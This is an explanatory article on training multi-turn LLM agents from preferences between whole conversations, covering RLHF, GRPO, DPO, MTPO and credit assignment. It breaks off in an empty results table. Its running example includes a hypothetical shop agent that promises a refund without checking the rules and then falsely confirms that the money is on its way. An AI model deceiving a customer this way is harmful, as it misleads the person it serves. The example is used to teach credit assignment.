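# Training Multi-Turn LLM Agents on Preferences Between Whole Conversations

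## What is a preference between whole conversations?

A preference between whole conversations is a judgment that one complete conversation went better than another that started from the same task. Developers use these judgments to train large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots, which write text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Such preferences matter most for agents, which are LLMs that work through a task over many turns by talking with a user or calling tools such as a search engine or a company database. An agent's early move can spoil or rescue something that happens much later, which a reader can see from the whole conversation but not from a single reply. However, the judgment does not show which move made the difference.

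Training on preferences grew out of reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program tries things, receives a number called a reward for how well they went, and becomes more likely to do what was rewarded more. Nobody can write a rule that computes the reward for much of what people want from an assistant. Picking the better of two attempts is far easier, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from these choices.

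### A refund in four turns

Suppose a customer asks an online shop's customer-service agent for a refund on a kettle. In its first turn, the agent asks for the order number, and she sends it. In its second turn, the agent looks up the order in the shop's database and finds that she bought the kettle 41 days ago. From here the conversation can go two ways.

In conversation A, the agent checks the refund rules in its third turn and finds that the shop gives refunds for 30 days and store credit after that. In its fourth turn, it explains this, offers the credit and ends the conversation. In conversation B, the agent instead promises a refund without checking the rules. The customer thanks it, and in its fourth turn the agent confirms that the money is on its way, although the shop will never send it, and ends the conversation. A judge who has the rules reads both conversations in full and picks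 A.

That verdict is a trajectory-level preference. This term and the others here come from reinforcement learning. A trajectory is the full record of a conversation, including the agent's turns and the replies to them. A turn is one complete contribution by the agent, either a message or a tool call. Replies from the customer and the database come from the environment. A judge who compared only the two candidate third turns would be giving a turn-level preference. The horizon, H, is the number of turns, which is 4 in both conversations. A and B have a shared prefix, which is the first two turns and the replies to them.

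The state is the information the agent has when it acts. At turn three, that is the customer's request, the order number and the purchase date. A policy is the model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability π(y | x) to each possible next turn y in state x. Suppose that at turn three the shop's agent checks the rules 60% of the time and promises a refund the other 40%. Preference training tries to change those two probabilities. The probability of the agent's whole side of a conversation is the product of the probabilities of its turns, as in *Trial and Error* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2024). A conversation differs from a long text because the agent's replies change what it reads next. In B, for example, the customer says thank you because of the promise. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of multi-turn interaction, reserves the word "interactive" for settings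 where the model's replies have this effect.

The ending scores 1 if the customer leaves with a correct answer and 0 if not. Suppose that after checking the rules, the agent explains them correctly nine times in ten, and that after a rash promise, it notices and corrects itself two times in ten. The Q-value of a turn is the expected final result if the agent takes that turn and then follows its usual policy. Checking has a Q-value of 0.9 and promising has one of 0.2. Before the agent chooses at turn three, the expected result is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. The advantage of a turn is its Q-value minus that expected result, which is +0.28 for checking and −0.42 for promising.

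If this agent always asks for the number and always looks up the order, those two turns have an advantage of zero, because they match what it does on average. The correct close in A raises the expected value from 0.9 to 1, an advantage of +0.10. The false confirmation in B lowers the expected value from 0.2 to 0, an advantage of −0.20. These figures are invented. In real training nobody knows the true values, and much of the research on multi-turn agents is about estimating them or training without them.

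### From a verdict to a score

Judges disagree with one another, and the same judge may waver, so a training method needs some account of how likely each verdict is. Most use the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each conversation has a hidden score r and that only the difference between two scores matters:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

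The left side is the probability that a judge prefers A to B, and σ is the logistic curve, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the formula gives 0.82, meaning that about 82 judges in a hundred would pick A. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same answer, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) likens these scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

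### Three routes to a trained model

The oldest of the three routes fits a reward model and then runs reinforcement learning against it. The reward model is a network that reads one attempt and outputs a score. Its training adjusts the scores until the verdicts in the data become as probable as possible under Bradley–Terry. The policy then learns to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

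where π_ref is the reference policy, a fixed copy of the starting model, and the KL divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from it. The number β sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because a reward model is reliable only on text like the text it learned from, and a policy that wanders off will find high scores that mean nothing.

The standard algorithm for this step, PPO, trains a second network alongside the policy, a critic that estimates how well things are going at each point. The critic is typically about as large as the policy itself. GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems, does without one. It runs the policy several times on the same task, scores each run (a rollout), and measures every score against the group:

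$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token of rollout i then receives the same advantage. The scores can come from a reward model or from a simple check of the final answer. Suppose the shop's agent handles the kettle request four times, three times as in A (reward 1) and once as in B (reward 0). The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each good conversation gets an advantage of +0.58 and the bad one gets −1.73. If all the rollouts in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the share of such groups as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the chance of success and G is the group size. With groups of eight and an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, the share is 43%.

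A second route drops the assumption that each attempt has a score. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three answers and three equally large groups of people, where each group has a preference about only one pair of answers. Overall, the population prefers the second answer to the first, the first to the third, and the third to the second, each by two to one, and no set of scores can reproduce this cycle. If one of the groups shrinks slightly, a policy that maximises a fitted reward will always give the same answer, even though a third of the people would prefer another.

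Munos and colleagues therefore train a preference model, which takes two attempts together and outputs the probability that a person would prefer the first. They then look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, called a Nash equilibrium. In the example, this policy mixes the three answers almost equally. To find it, they train the policy against a blend of itself and its earlier versions, using the probability of winning as the reward. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) extends this method to conversations. The current policy produces two complete conversations from the same start, and the preference model compares how they ended. The Q-value of a turn becomes the probability that the finished conversation beats one from the opposing policy, minus a penalty for diverging from the reference policy. The opposing conversation starts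 from the beginning, so the value of checking the refund rules at turn three depends partly on comparisons with conversations that never reached that point.

The third route trains the policy on the pairs directly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), noticed that the objective above has a known best solution. The ideal policy takes the reference policy's probability for each reply, multiplies it by e^(r/β), and rescales so that everything adds up to one. Read backwards, the same equation recovers the reward from the probabilities: r equals β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That extra term is very expensive to compute. But Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels, and what remains is a loss that needs no reward model and no reinforcement learning:

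$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here y_w is the preferred reply and y_l the rejected one. Each training step raises the probability of y_w and lowers that of y_l, with the largest changes on pairs the policy still ranks wrongly. At the start, the policy equals the reference, so both logarithms are zero and the implied probability that y_w is preferred is 50%. With β at 0.1, doubling the probability of y_w and halving that of y_l raises this figure only to 53%, so a small β lets the policy move far from the starting model. In experiments with models of up to six billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as the RL methods of the time on summarisation and single-turn dialogue. The formula covers one reply to one prompt, and applying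 it to a conversation that also contains someone else's words requires further justification.

GRPO and self-play need on-policy data, which means fresh attempts by the model in its current state, whereas the original form of DPO works from a fixed collection of preference pairs.

### Where the comparisons come from

Christiano and colleagues set the pattern by collecting preferences from people. They showed contractors pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and asked which they preferred. A typical answer took three to five seconds. With 900 comparisons and less than an hour of the researchers' time, a simulated robot learned to do backflips, a task for which nobody had written a reward. The reward model gave every step of a clip a reward, but only the sum had to agree with the contractor's choice. The team noted that Riad Akrour and co-authors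 had used preferences over whole trajectories in 2012 and 2014, in much simpler domains. Clips were a compromise, because a longer clip taught the model more per comparison but less per frame.

With language models, the unit of comparison became a single reply. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), labellers read a book excerpt and chose the best of four continuations. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers held real conversations, but at every turn they chose between two possible replies and continued from the one they picked, which produced about four comparisons per conversation. *Constitutional AI* (2022) also describes a data point as a prompt with a pair of responses.

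People also judge longer stretches of conversation. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, a visitor writes to two anonymous models at once and votes for one. The site had gathered more than 240,000 votes when *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) described it. Visitors can continue the conversation before voting (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026), so a vote can cover one exchange or several. The site uses these votes to rank models.

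The judge can also be another LLM. Lang and colleagues built a test bed in which one model plays a teacher and another plays a student with particular learning habits. Google's Gemini Ultra read a description of good teaching and two lessons, then answered 1 or 2 to pick the better one. The researchers say the goal in this setting is to match Gemini's preferences, and that a human rater would only be a stand-in for them. How well such judges agree with people is a separate question.

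In the remaining kind of data nobody compares anything. Song and colleagues worked with three simulated environments (online shopping, science experiments and household chores) that return a score between 0 and 1 when an episode ends. They let the agent attempt each training task, set its score beside that of a recorded expert attempt, and called the higher one "preferred". If the scores were equal they threw the pair away. Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, sample four attempts per question and rank them by

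$$S = R - 0.05\,\frac{U}{U_{\max}} - 0.05\,\frac{T}{T_{\max}}$$

where R is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, U counts tool calls and T counts turns. The best attempt becomes the preferred trajectory and the worst the rejected one. The penalties never exceed 0.1 in total, so a correct attempt always outranks a wrong one. But when all four are correct, the slowest correct attempt becomes the rejected example. Applied to the shop, this rule would favour skipping the refund check whenever the order happened to qualify anyway.

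Much of the work on agents uses pairs of this kind, which are outcome rewards (one score for a complete trajectory) in another form. The pairs leave out the size of the difference, so scores of 0.9 and 0.1 yield the same label as scores of 0.6 and 0.5. Training on such pairs also resembles training on the rewards directly. Truong and colleagues prove that with rewards of 0 or 1, and without the clipping that GRPO normally applies to large updates, GRPO's gradient is an average over all pairs of one success and one failure, where each pair pushes the probability of the success up and that of the failure down. DPO applied to trajectories has a gradient of the same form but gives each pair a different positive weight. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives a similar pairwise form for GRPO.

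The same push does not guarantee the same results, because the weights and the choice of training conversations still differ. In Truong and colleagues' experiments, an agent trained with trajectory-level DPO alone answered 61.6% of the questions in Bamboogle, a search-based test, compared with 69.6% for one trained with a variant of GRPO. Success with score-built pairs is evidence about learning from task success, but little evidence about learning from human judgement. For example, two kettle conversations that both apply the rules correctly would get the same task score, even if one were kind and the other curt. Song and colleagues' procedure would discard that pair, although most customers would prefer one of the conversations.

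### Which turn earned the verdict?

The judgment on the kettle conversations, whatever its source, is a single bit saying that A is better than B. Credit assignment means working out how much each turn contributed to the final result. With the invented probabilities above, we can work out the correct credit for each turn in this example and compare it with the credit GRPO assigns in the group of four.

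| Turn | True advantage in A | GRPO's in A | True advantage in B | GRPO's in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ask for the order number | 0 | +0.58 | 0 | −1.73 |
| 2. Look up the order | 0 | +0.58 | 0 | −1.73 |
| 3. Check the rules (A) or promise a refund (B) | +0.28 | +0.58 | −0.42 | −1.73 |
| 4. Close | +0.10 | +0.58 | −0.20 | −1.73 |

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the two columns have different scales and only the pattern within each column matters. In B, the sensible request for an order number gets the same penalty as the false promise. Splitting the conversation into one training example per turn does not help by itself. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026) points out that a direct adaptation of GRPO copies the trajectory's advantage onto each example. Trajectory-level DPO has the same weakness, as Truong and colleagues acknowledge for their own version.

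Some of the damage cancels out. If the agent asks for the order number in identical words in all four conversations, three pushes of +0.58 roughly cancel one of −1.73. But an agent that samples its words rarely phrases a question the same way twice. If B happens to contain the politest version of the request, training will discourage politeness because of a promise made two turns later. Averaging out such accidents requires collecting many conversations. *Drowning in Routine* (2026) describes the effect in statistical terms: under trajectory-level credit, routine turns add noise to the gradient without adding any expected signal.

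Four turns is also very short. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for LLMs, reports that typical agent trajectories run from 10 to more than 100 turns, and that one software-repair set-up averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. At that length, when a conversation is penalized for one wrong tool call at turn three, dozens of correct actions after it are penalized too.

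## Why judge the whole conversation instead of each reply?

Someone who reads a reply on its own often cannot tell whether it was good. Judging the whole conversation has a drawback, though, because a bad rating also counts against dozens of turns that had nothing wrong with them. Judging each reply would avoid this, and developers have often collected preferences that way.

A clarifying question is the usual example. Suppose ten people ask an assistant who won the football championship, and six mean American football while four mean soccer. If the assistant answers about American football, it satisfies six people. Asking which sport they mean satisfies nobody at first, but if the assistant then answers correctly nine times in ten, nine people get what they wanted. A rater comparing only these two replies will probably pick the answer. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation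 Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, speculate that this is why chatbots tend to guess what a user meant.

Lang and colleagues, who developed Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), go further and warn that collecting preferences on single turns can build in harmful biases, because the quality of a turn depends on what the agent does later. Their other example is a seller who opens with too high a price, which looks like a mistake on its own but may be part of a plan to raise the final price. A plan that succeeds this way can also harm the customer. Tests can also miss such effects. Li and colleagues call a test static when the model's reply has no influence on what comes next, so nobody answers the clarifying question. They classify most benchmarks of the widely used MT-Bench type as static.

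None of this strictly requires comparing two complete conversations. A judge could choose between two replies after seeing how the conversation continues from each. This would also assign credit to a single turn.

### Scoring a reply by what follows it

Zhang, Knox and Choi used short factual queries that people had typed into Google, along with the answers that several annotators considered correct. They assumed that each answer was the one a different user wanted. For each query, a model proposed six clarifying questions. A simulated user replied to each question, and another model gave a final answer. They scored each clarifying question by the share of users who got the answer they wanted, then used pairs of higher- and lower-scoring questions as training data for DPO. They call these labels double-turn preferences.

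Pooling users' votes matters as much as including the extra turn. Someone who meant American football gets the right answer whether the model answers directly or asks a question first, and Zhang and colleagues break such ties in favour of answering directly, to discourage needless questions. If only that person voted, the direct answer would win even with the extra turn included, but the question wins because users who meant soccer vote too.

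For comparison, the team ranked the same candidate questions with an existing reward model trained on 3.8 million preferences between single replies. The scores below are F1 on 1,960 test queries. F1 measures how well the set of answers given matches the set wanted.

| Base model | No preference training | DPO with single-turn reward model | DPO with double-turn labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
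| Llama 3 (8B) | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma (7B) | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

The double-turn labels beat the single-turn ones by 4.4 to 5.6 points. However, every model in this table always asks a question, so the comparison tests which question to ask and provides little evidence about whether to ask one. In a separate experiment, a Llama 2 model could either ask or answer. It scored 24.3, against 23.4 when it answered directly just as often but on randomly chosen queries. That experiment didn't include the single-turn reward model, so the evidence on the original example, a question against an answer, is weaker than the evidence on which question to ask.

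The simulated user also knew the right answer, unlike a real person asking the question. The researchers threw out replies that contained the answer itself, but hints could still get through. Double-turn training raised Llama 2's score from 31.0 to 38.3 even on queries with only one correct answer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions help on these queries too, but hints from the simulated user would also raise the score.

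Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, look further ahead. They score a reply m at turn j by the conversations that could follow it:

$$\mathrm{MR}(m_j) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{future}}\big[\,R^*(t_{1:j} \cup \text{future})\,\big]$$

Here t₁:ⱼ is the conversation up to and including the reply, and R* is a score for the whole conversation. The formula gives the reply's Q-value, which the team estimated by having GPT-4o-mini play a user with a goal and continuing the conversation for w more turns. R* adds task success to an LLM's rating of qualities such as engagement, then subtracts a penalty for length. The team used the estimated Q-values to rank replies for DPO and as rewards for PPO.

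In one of their cases, a user wants a Python function that splits a text file into words, but does not say how to handle punctuation or very common words. Reply A guesses and writes the code, while reply B asks the user. An LLM that rated each reply's helpfulness in isolation preferred A. Both replies scored zero on a test of the code, since A's program was wrong and B had not written one. With two or three simulated turns added, B scored far higher, because the user's answers led to a working program.

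A broader test on document writing compared rewards that included the next one, two or three turns with three rewards based only on the immediate reply. Including future turns produced better documents with less text to read. One of the immediate rewards used the same formula with zero future turns, so the improvement in this test came from including those turns.

The gains on the tasks were modest in absolute terms. Llama 3.1 8B solved 16.5% of a set of hard maths problems after training with online DPO, compared with 12.5% for the original model when prompted to ask questions. On coding, the figures were 13.0% and 11.0%. The team also tried the coding-trained model on a reading test that mixes ambiguous and clear questions. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% before training, but answered only 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90%, so it had partly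 learned to ask more often whether or not there was a reason to.

Wu and colleagues also had 201 online workers write documents with an assistant. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM than with the original model, and the work took 10.4% less time. One worker complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given. The study had no assistant trained on immediate rewards, so it supports the training as a whole but does not show how much the simulated futures contributed.

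### How MTPO works

MTPO drops the labels on single replies and instead compares the final states of two conversations about the same task. In a dialogue, the final state contains the whole transcript, so the comparison covers every message, not only the last.

A preference model learns to predict these verdicts, and the aim is again a Nash equilibrium, a policy whose worst win rate against any other policy is as high as possible:

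$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

Every policy wins half the time against itself, so the highest win rate a policy can guarantee against all opponents is one half. MTPO keeps the KL penalty for deviating from the reference policy, weighted by β.

To train single turns towards this aim, Lang and colleagues use a Q-value that depends on two policies: π, which finishes the conversation after turn y in state x, and the opponent π′, which holds a complete conversation of its own from the start:

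$$Q^{\pi,\pi'}(x_h, y_h) = \mathbb{E}\Big[P(x_{H+1} \succ \pi') - \beta \sum_{h'=h}^{H} \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})[x_{h'}] \,\Big|\, x_h, y_h\Big]$$

Take the shop's agent with the kettle request, which ends well 62% of the time. Suppose the judge always prefers a good ending to a bad one and tosses a coin when both are good or both are bad. Against another conversation by the same agent, a good ending wins with probability 0.38 + 0.62/2 = 0.69, and a bad one wins with probability 0.38/2 = 0.19. Checking the rules at turn three leads to a good ending nine times in ten, so its Q-value is 0.9 × 0.69 + 0.1 × 0.19 = 0.64. The rash promise comes to 0.29. (The penalty is zero here, because the agent has not yet moved from the reference policy.)

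The opponent starts from the beginning even when the choice is at turn three. This is because the best of all the agents that reach turn three in this way could still lose to one that avoids that situation, for example by reading the refund rules first.

Lang and colleagues prove that the gain in win rate from changing the policy breaks down into a sum of gains at single turns, measured with this Q-value. Each turn can therefore have its own update:

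$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\beta\eta}\;\pi_t(y \mid x)^{1-\beta\eta}\;e^{\,\eta\,Q(x,y)}$$

where η is the step size. In the first round, the current policy and the reference are the same, so the shop's agent starts with 0.6 for checking and 0.4 for promising. With η = 2, the first number grows by a factor of e^1.28 and the second by e^0.58. After rescaling, the agent checks the rules 75% of the time. In the next round it faces this improved version of itself, and a good ending now wins only 64% of the time. This is the self-play in MTPO: the opponent gets better along with the agent.

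In the kettle example, all preferences follow from one score, so training on an ordinary reward would have much the same result. The results differ when preferences are circular, as in the three-answer example from Munos and colleagues. The equilibrium is then a mixture that no policy beats more than half the time. A customer may still get an answer they dislike, because the guarantee is about win rates over the whole population.

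The KL price weakens the guarantee a little. If π* is the equilibrium, a rival π can still win up to

$$P(\pi \succ \pi^*) \le \tfrac{1}{2} + \beta\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]$$

of its contests, so one that moves much further from the reference policy may win more than half of them. In exchange, the penalty ensures that there is exactly one equilibrium.

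Lang and colleagues prove that MTPO converges to the equilibrium. After t rounds, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the current policy is at most 32HB²/(β²(t+1)), where H is the number of turns and B bounds the size of the Q-values. Doubling the number of rounds roughly halves the bound. However, B can grow with H, and then the bound grows with the cube of H. The proof also assumes exact Q-values and a policy that the algorithm can adjust separately in every possible state. Neither assumption holds for a language model. For the experiments, the team trained a critic to estimate one value per turn and left out the term that keeps each policy close to the previous one. The theorem is a reason to try the method on language models, but it does not cover these experiments.

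The experiments include two variants. In MTPO-τ, the agent plays a blend of its current policy and the reference policy, which makes the two conversations in a pair more varied. Multi-turn RLHF uses the same updates as MTPO but fits a Bradley–Terry reward to finished conversations. Comparing it with MTPO helps separate the effect of judging whole conversations from the effect of the game.

### A lesson and a car sale

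The main test, called Education Dialogue, is the simulated classroom in which Gemini Ultra picks the better of two lessons. The team first had Gemini write complete lessons, playing both teacher and student. For each lesson, Gemini was given a topic such as photosynthesis, the student's favourite way of learning, and how the student reacts to anything else, such as by getting rude or anxious. The team then trained one T5 model, an older type of language model, on the teacher's lines and another on the student's. These models had 770 million or 3 billion parameters. The test doesn't measure whether the student learned anything. Gemini Ultra is instructed to judge lessons by elements "other than whether the student was able to understand the topic", such as clarity, enthusiasm and encouragement to ask questions.

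The researchers built two single-turn baselines. For "single-turn-reward", the judge read the conversation so far and two possible replies, and predicted which would lead to the better lesson. For "single-turn-value", the lesson continued to its end after each reply, and the judge compared the finished lessons. The table shows the share of comparisons won by the first-named method. The Flan-T5 column averages three training runs of each method.

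| Comparison | Flan-T5 XL as judge | Gemini Ultra, 770M models | Gemini Ultra, 3B models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn RLHF vs single-turn-reward RLHF | 60% | 55% | 82% |
| Multi-turn RLHF vs single-turn-value RLHF | 59% | not tested | not tested |
| MTPO-τ vs single-turn-reward RLHF | 65% | 72% | about 94% |
| MTPO-τ vs single-turn-value RLHF | 63% | not tested | not tested |
| MTPO-τ vs multi-turn RLHF | 59% | 71% | 86% |

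The 94% is approximate because the published win rates, 0.951 for MTPO-τ and 0.069 for its opponent, add up to more than one.

Lang and colleagues take these results as support for conversation-level feedback, and the multi-turn methods won every one of these comparisons. But the single-turn-value baseline also lost to MTPO, even though its labels came from finished lessons and so already included delayed effects. Missing information about later turns therefore cannot explain that loss. The baseline also won only 48.5% of its comparisons with the one whose judge had to guess how the lesson would continue. The team suggests that its labels went out of date as the teacher changed, because the simulated endings came from an earlier version of the teacher. They also suggest that it lost because it compared only conversations with the same opening, whereas MTPO compares lessons that differ from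 the start.

The results are also in doubt because Gemini Ultra both supplied the training preferences and graded the models, so a high score means that the model matched Gemini's preferences. MTPO-τ won by smaller margins when the judge was Flan-T5, which did not supply training preferences. The Flan-T5 win rates also give no consistent ranking of the methods. Multi-turn RLHF beat single-turn-reward RLHF 60% of the time, but it beat the model without any preference training less often (79%) than single-turn-reward RLHF did (84%). Circular preferences or differences between training runs could explain this.

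In the second test, Car Dealer, an agent tried to sell a car to a simulated customer for as much as possible. The true reward was the sale price, and the researchers computed preferences from it with the Bradley–Terry formula.

| Method | Source of feedback | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | True reward | 58.4 |
| MTPO | True preferences | 57.1 |
| Multi-turn RLHF | Learned reward model | 53.2 |
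| MTPO | Learned preference model | 58.6 |

MTPO came close to ordinary RL with less information. Its lead over RLHF cannot come from handling circular preferences, because all the preferences were generated from a single score. Lang and colleagues suggest that a preference model may generalise better than a reward model. Strangely, MTPO also did better with a learned imitation of the preferences than with the true ones, which is a reason not to read much into gaps of a point or two. The test included no single-turn method, so it cannot show whether it is better to judge replies or whole conversations.

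### What later work has changed

The researchers called MTPO a proof of concept in 2024 because they had used small models and simulated settings. The idea that outdated labels hurt the performance of the single-turn-value baseline has since gained some support. In the kettle example, a rash promise is worth 0.2 because the agent corrects itself only two times in ten. If training raises this to eight times in ten, the promise is worth 0.8, and labels based on the old value are wrong.

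Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, deal with this by refreshing the values. They let the agent hold a batch of conversations, train a model to predict the final result from each turn, and use its predictions as the reward for ordinary single-turn GRPO. Then they put the new agent to work and start again. They prove that if the new policy chooses turns with at least as high an average Q-value as the old one in every state, it does at least as well over whole conversations. (REFUEL, from 2024, instead restarts the conversation from a chosen point to estimate such values.)

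They tested this on six negotiation games between two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, over four rounds of 400 conversations. The score combines the quality of the deal with the speed of reaching it. In a game about dividing books, hats and balls, their method scored 0.70, compared with 0.58 for GRPO that used only each turn's immediate reward. In a negotiation over five project issues, it scored 0.65 against 0.55. But the two methods scored nearly the same in haggling over a single price (0.55 against 0.54) and sharing out camping supplies (0.45 against 0.46). The best result in the camping game (0.54) came from a method that labelled each message by whether its conversation ended in a deal.

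So single-turn training can produce good multi-turn behaviour if the reward for each turn includes its later effects and stays up to date. How much this helps depends on the task. Jiang and colleagues did not compare their method with MTPO, and their rewards were deal outcomes, not preferences.

In *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games*, Wu, Viano and colleagues (2025) argue for bringing back judgements of individual turns. They also look for a Nash equilibrium, but they compare the two conversations after every turn and add up the wins, which they say helps a model learn which steps were wrong. In theory, their algorithm is also faster, coming within a distance ε of the equilibrium in a number of updates proportional to 1/ε, compared with 1/ε² for MTPO.

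But adding up the wins changes the goal. A clarifying question would lose the comparison after turn one and win the one after turn two, so the result is a draw if the conversation ends there. At least for short conversations, the original objection to judging each reply then applies again.

Human judgements also provide some evidence in favour of judging single turns. *InterMT* (2025) introduced a dataset in which people judged both single turns and whole conversations that mix text and images. Models of the turn-level preferences generally captured people's values better than models of the conversation-level ones. This may be because single turns are easier to judge consistently, which would make turn-level preferences a better target for a model to learn, even if they leave out some of what matters.

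The most serious caveat is that nearly all of these experiments rely on simulated users. A reply's delayed effect is largely the user's reaction to it, so if the simulated reaction is wrong, the label is wrong too. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 LLM simulators with 451 people on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. The simulators were too cooperative and rarely showed realistic frustration or ambiguity, and agents succeeded more often with them than with people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate on τ-bench's retail tasks shifted by up to 9 points depending on which LLM played the customer. Compared with results from people in four countries, simulation overestimated agents' success on moderately difficult tasks but underestimated it on hard ones.

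Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested how the choice of simulated user affects training. They trained a 3-billion-parameter assistant with GRPO, using one score per conversation from LLM judges, and changed only the simulated user. One simulator was an LLM instructed to act as a user, and the other was the same LLM fine-tuned on messages real people had written to chatbots. 283 people compared the resulting assistants on writing tasks. The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator won 51% of comparisons against the untrained one, which is no detectable improvement, while the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58%.

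The first assistant improved, but much of the gain was limited to the role-playing user it trained with. Its score from the LLM judges rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 with that user, but only from 60.9 to 72.9 with the fine-tuned user. A larger role-playing model did not help, but a larger fine-tuned one did. For agents with tools, a larger simulator may not always be better either. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained an agent with a smaller and a larger simulator, and which worked better depended on who played the user in the test and when training stopped. Those results came from single runs, and the differences were within the noise.

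The 51% is hard to reconcile with the results of CollabLLM, which also trained with a role-playing LLM and still pleased its 201 human users. The two studies used different models and rewards, and they also collected human judgments differently. CollabLLM's participants worked with one assistant and rated the interaction every three turns and again at the end. In the study by Suh and colleagues, people saw two replies side by side at every turn and picked the one they preferred. That puts an assistant that asks a useful question at a disadvantage because the benefit appears only in later turns, the same problem that led researchers to look beyond single replies.

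## How is a model trained directly on pairs of trajectories?

MTPO needs a preference model, a critic and new conversations throughout training. A method that takes fewer resources is to collect pairs of finished conversations and apply DPO to them, treating each conversation as one long reply.

The log-probability of the agent's side of a conversation is a sum over its turns, so the DPO loss becomes

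$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = \beta \sum_{h=1}^{H_w} \log \frac{\pi(y_h^w \mid x_h^w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_h^w \mid x_h^w)} - \beta \sum_{h=1}^{H_l} \log \frac{\pi(y_h^l \mid x_h^l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_h^l \mid x_h^l)}$$

where w marks the preferred conversation and l the rejected one. The sums cover only the agent's turns. A customer's reply to a given message is equally likely whichever model wrote the message, so the customer's words cancel in each ratio. In practice, Song and colleagues mask them, which means leaving their tokens out of the loss.

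The slope of −log σ(Δ) is −σ(−Δ), so the chain rule gives the gradient:

$$\nabla \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H_w} \nabla \log \pi(y_h^w \mid x_h^w) - \sum_{h=1}^{H_l} \nabla \log \pi(y_h^l \mid x_h^l)\right]$$

Moving against this gradient raises the probability of every preferred turn and lowers that of every rejected turn. The same factor, βσ(−Δ), weights every turn's gradient. It starts at β/2, because Δ is initially zero, and shrinks for all turns at once as the policy learns to rank the pair correctly.

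In the refund example with β = 0.1, the factor is 0.05 for each of the eight turns. In A, checking the rules and explaining them both get +0.05, although checking had almost three times the advantage. In B, the rash promise and the false confirmation both get −0.05. The first two turns are the same in A and B, so the pushes on them cancel. As with GRPO, they would not cancel if A and B worded those turns differently.

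(Equal factors do not mean equal changes in probability, because a long or unlikely turn has a larger gradient of its own. But that has nothing to do with how much the turn contributed.)

### ETO: learning from failed attempts

Song and colleagues use this loss in Exploration-Based Trajectory Optimization (ETO). They first fine-tune an agent to imitate expert conversations, then pair its failures with the expert's successes on the same tasks. After training on these pairs with DPO, the agent attempts the tasks again and the cycle repeats. Each round uses the agent from the end of the previous round as its reference policy, so the factor returns to β/2 at the start of each round.

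The three simulated environments are WebShop for shopping, ScienceWorld for experiments and ALFWorld for chores. The scores are average rewards out of 100 for Llama 2 7B. "Unseen" tasks differ from the training tasks in some important way, such as boiling lead after training on boiling water.

| Method | WebShop | ScienceWorld seen | ScienceWorld unseen | ALFWorld seen | ALFWorld unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
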